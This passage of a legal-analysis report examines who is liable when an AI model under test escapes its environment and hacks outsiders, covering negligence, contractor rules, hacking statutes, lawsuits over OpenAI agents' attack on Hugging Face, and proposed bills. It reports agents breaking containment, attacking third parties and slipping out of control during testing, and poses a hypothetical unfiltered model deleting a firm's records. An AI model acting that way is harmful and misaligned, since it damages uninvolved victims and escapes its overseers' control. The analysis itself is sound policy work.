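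| White House Accord | Nobody by law; signatories promise outside assessments | Expected | Not defined | No legal duty | Nobody |

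## Who is liable when a test harms an outsider

Penalties under the state safety laws go to the state, so a company that suffers a break-in during a test has to bring its own claim to recover its losses. Suppose a contractor leaves a route to the internet open, and a developer's model, running with the filters that block hacking turned off, breaks into a twelve-person booking software firm. The model copies customer records and deletes some accounts. The firm pays investigators $60,000 and loses $40,000 of business while its service is down. It never agreed to take part in the test and has no contract with anyone who ran it.

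No court has yet ruled on such a case. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The booking firm's lawyers would have to argue from much older rules, which differ between the United States and England.

### Negligence

The most obvious claim is negligence, because it does not require intent to harm. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the US Congress, a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The booking firm would have to prove all four against each defendant.

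| Element | Against the contractor | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | It runs hacking tests that could reach strangers | It supplies a model that it suspects can hack |
| Breach | It left a route open and did not look for one | It switched off the filters without proof that the network was sealed |
| Causation | On a sealed network, the model could not have reached the firm | If it had insisted on proof, somebody would have found the route |
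| Loss | Investigators' fees, lost business, deleted records | The same |

Duty should be the easiest to prove, because courts usually impose a duty of care on people whose own activity creates a foreseeable danger of injury or property damage to strangers.

Whether a tester breached its duty of care depends on what a careful tester would have done, and there is little agreement about that yet. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes measures such as restricting network traffic and isolating passwords as recognised practice, but not as a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside testers will help later claimants, because they show what one developer considers necessary. They would help less with an earlier break-in, since American courts do not normally let a claimant use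 precautions the defendant adopted afterwards to prove negligence. A court might still admit Anthropic's statement that either firm could have prevented the 2026 incidents, because it describes the failure rather than a precaution taken afterwards.

The contractor would blame the developer's model for the injury, and the developer would blame the contractor's network. Both could be right, since an injury can have several causes. Either might also argue that the model's own decision to attack a stranger broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak when the precautions were needed to prevent just such an attack, and California forbids one version of it. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues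 OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The section covers both firms, though each may still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or blame the other.

The claim is most likely to fail because of the type of loss. Courts in both countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss that does not follow from personal injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim by businesses that lost customers when residents moved away because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The booking firm has a better case because the model entered the firm's own systems. But the firm would still need to persuade a judge that deleting records damages property, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. Damage would be even harder to show if the model had only copied the records.

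Product liability offers little help because it normally applies to products that a company has sold or distributed, and this developer had only given a contractor access to its model for a test.

### When a client answers for its contractor

Suppose the booking firm can prove that the contractor was careless but not that the developer was. Unlike an employer, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, a client is not usually liable for the negligence of an independent firm it has hired. Section 409 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, states this rule for physical harm, which includes damage to property. The usual reason for the rule is that the contractor controls how it does the work and can add the cost of insurance to its price. English law has the same general rule, and both countries have exceptions.

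A client may be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. Before July 2026, a developer that hired a well-funded specialist already working for its main competitors would probably have avoided liability for that choice. Hiring the same specialist in September without asking what had changed would have been much harder to defend.

The second exception covers a client that keeps control over part of the work and uses that control carelessly. Suppose the developer wrote the model's instructions and had to approve the network plan. If it approved a plan that showed the open route, the booking firm would have a good argument against it. Under the Restatement, a general right to inspect the work or order it stopped is usually not enough. This rule gives developers an awkward incentive to stay away, since supervising a contractor closely exposes them to more liability. The incentive is weaker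 for a developer that switches off the filters, because it may be negligent itself if it then stays away.

The two countries differ most on the exception for inherently dangerous work. In the United States, a client can be liable if the work is especially dangerous without particular precautions and the contractor fails to take them. Testing an unfiltered hacking model that needs a sealed network fits this description well, but most of the cases involve construction and bodily injury, and a judge might not extend them to a database. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008) that the equivalent rule covers only activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking test on a sealed network is fairly safe, so the booking firm would probably lose this argument in England.

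Finally, some duties are non-delegable, which means that a client who hires somebody to perform them remains liable if that person is careless. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a girl who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court applied the rule mainly to people already in the defendant's care, such as pupils and patients. The booking firm had no such relationship with the developer. In the United States, a statute that required developers to seal their test networks could create a non-delegable duty, but the state safety laws don't require this.

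### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it may not cover the booking firm's losses. American hacking law fits those losses better. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets victims sue for the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data, and for revenue lost while a service was down, usually if the total reaches $5,000 within a year. The firm's whole $100,000 might qualify. But somebody must have violated the Act, and the relevant offences require a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or intentionally caused damage. Nobody at either company meant the model to enter the booking firm's systems. The Act also excludes claims for negligently designed software.

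Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent (Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity* could clarify how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, says the question is whether an AI company breaks the law when a customer wants its agent to shop on Amazon and Amazon objects. The appeal involves a person who chose to send the agent to the site, which nobody did in the booking firm's case.

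Prosecutors face a similar obstacle under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 requires them to prove that the defendant made a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that the defendant knew this at the time. The defendant need not have had a particular computer in mind. An engineer who starts a capture-the-flag run intends the model to break into a computer that the contractor owns and has agreed to let it attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible gap in the Act, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real damage should be an offence.

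In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. The comparison therefore fits the damage but not the access, because Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers.

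Recklessness doesn't fill this gap, because it can replace intent only for the damage. The CFAA covers reckless damage only if the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Section 3 of the UK Act covers recklessness about impairing a computer only if the person knew the act was unauthorised. Even an extremely careless test is therefore not a crime under these provisions if everyone involved believed that the model was attacking only the contractor's machines.

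Ignoring warning signs is more serious. Suppose the contractor's duty officer notices on Monday that the model is inside the booking firm's network, and restarts the run on Tuesday to get a result. The officer now knows whose system it is and that nobody gave permission. American law can also treat people as knowing something if they thought it highly likely and took active steps to avoid confirming it.

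Proving knowledge is harder when different people saw different signs, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what several employees knew, but they have been less willing to find an intention that no single employee had. OpenAI's staff also knew that agents had reached the internet, which is different from knowing that the agents would attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as Lawfare notes, but no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone by mid-November.

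### Who pays after a successful claim

An indemnity changes which company finally bears the cost, but not what the victim can claim. Suppose a California court awards the booking firm its $100,000 and finds the contractor 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Each defendant is liable for the whole of this kind of loss, so the booking firm can collect the full amount from the developer, with or without an indemnity. Without one, the developer can then seek $70,000 from the contractor. If the contractor has promised to cover all losses from its network, the developer can seek the full $100,000. But if the contractor has only $20,000, the developer bears the other $80,000.

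In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the firm would get $30,000 from the developer and would have to sue the contractor for the rest. A contractor's promise to cover the developer's losses would not help the firm recover its own. Suing the contractor could also be difficult if, like Irregular, it is based in another country.

The booking firm first has to learn that a break-in happened and who caused it. The developer and contractor hold the transcripts and network logs, which will usually be the best evidence. ComplexDiscovery says that a company may have to preserve such logs once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. A federal court can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, but reserves the harshest penalties for one that meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A contractor that deleted its logs on a normal schedule, before anyone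 suspected a break-in, would probably face no penalty.

### A government institute as tester

Liability changes if a government institute ran the test. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 the government is liable for its staff's negligence much as a private employer would be. Prosecutors cannot normally charge the Crown itself, though they may charge an official. The institute found no real-world harm from its July incident, so there may be no loss to claim for.

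In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim against the government for property damaged by the negligence of federal employees, but not of contractors. A victim must file a claim with the agency before suing. The Act also excludes claims over decisions that involve a judgement about policy. A decision to leave a test online because real attackers have internet access would probably be excluded, but an employee's failure to follow a mandatory written rule to check the network would not.

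The developer isn't the institute's client in the ordinary sense, so the booking firm would struggle to hold it liable for the institute's mistakes. The firm could still claim that the developer was itself negligent, for example by not warning the institute that a new model was much more likely to attack outsiders.

### Lawsuits and investigations since the incidents

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI faced at least three lawsuits over its agents' attacks, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several organisations.

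| Who acted | Against whom | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, on September 29 | OpenAI | California's hacking and unfair competition laws | A ban on entering others' systems without permission, and safer development |
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Alleged danger to Floridians and misleading claims | No new models without guardrails that a third party has approved |
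| California's attorney general, on November 16 | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, repayment, surrender of profits and penalties |
| FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and reportedly METR | Consumer protection law | Documents, so far |

LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing someone to access them. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted alone, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Because Hugging Face has not joined the case, LASST must also show that it suffered harm itself. It argues that the attack forced it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar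 argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The booking firm would not need this argument, because the hacking law lets a computer's owner sue directly and recover the cost of checking for damage.

California attorney general Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI largely avoids the problem of intent, because neither of his claims depends on proving that someone at the company wanted a break-in. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

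IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that no court has ruled on these allegations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, though the state could argue for a much higher count. Hacked companies would probably receive little, because the state wants repayment of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and a break-in usually costs its victim money without enriching OpenAI.

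The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and third parties would receive demands later, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the investigation also covers METR, so outside assessors may have to explain their work to a regulator.

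Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to describing agents as having wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). This is a good reply to a developer that blames its model, but it does not quite fit the booking firm's case, because nobody told the model to attack that firm. A claim of careless supervision would fit better. Even if the FTC wins, the booking firm may receive nothing, because in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the agency's power to recover money for victims.

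All three lawsuits focus on tests that OpenAI ran itself. No company whose systems a model entered from Irregular's environment appears to have sued Irregular or a developer, so these cases are unlikely to decide when a developer is liable for its contractor's actions. The FTC's investigation could clarify this because it includes Anthropic, but the agency has not disclosed what it is asking about contractors.

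### Proposed changes to the law

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the CFAA's requirement of intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers who fail to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. In the booking firm's case, the contractor would probably be the operator, and the developer could hardly deny knowing about an ability it had commissioned the test to measure. The bill's weakness is that "had reason to know" is close to ordinary negligence, which is a harsh basis for imprisoning someone, though easier to justify as a basis for compensation.

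Ohm suggested that lawmakers consider strict liability, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful. He would limit it to physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so the booking firm would not benefit. Hawley's principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", would cover the firm, but it does not establish whether the developer or the contractor is responsible. The panel that Keith describes also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which US nuclear plants carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund for hacking tests could compensate a small victim before the developer and contractor resolve which of them owes the money.
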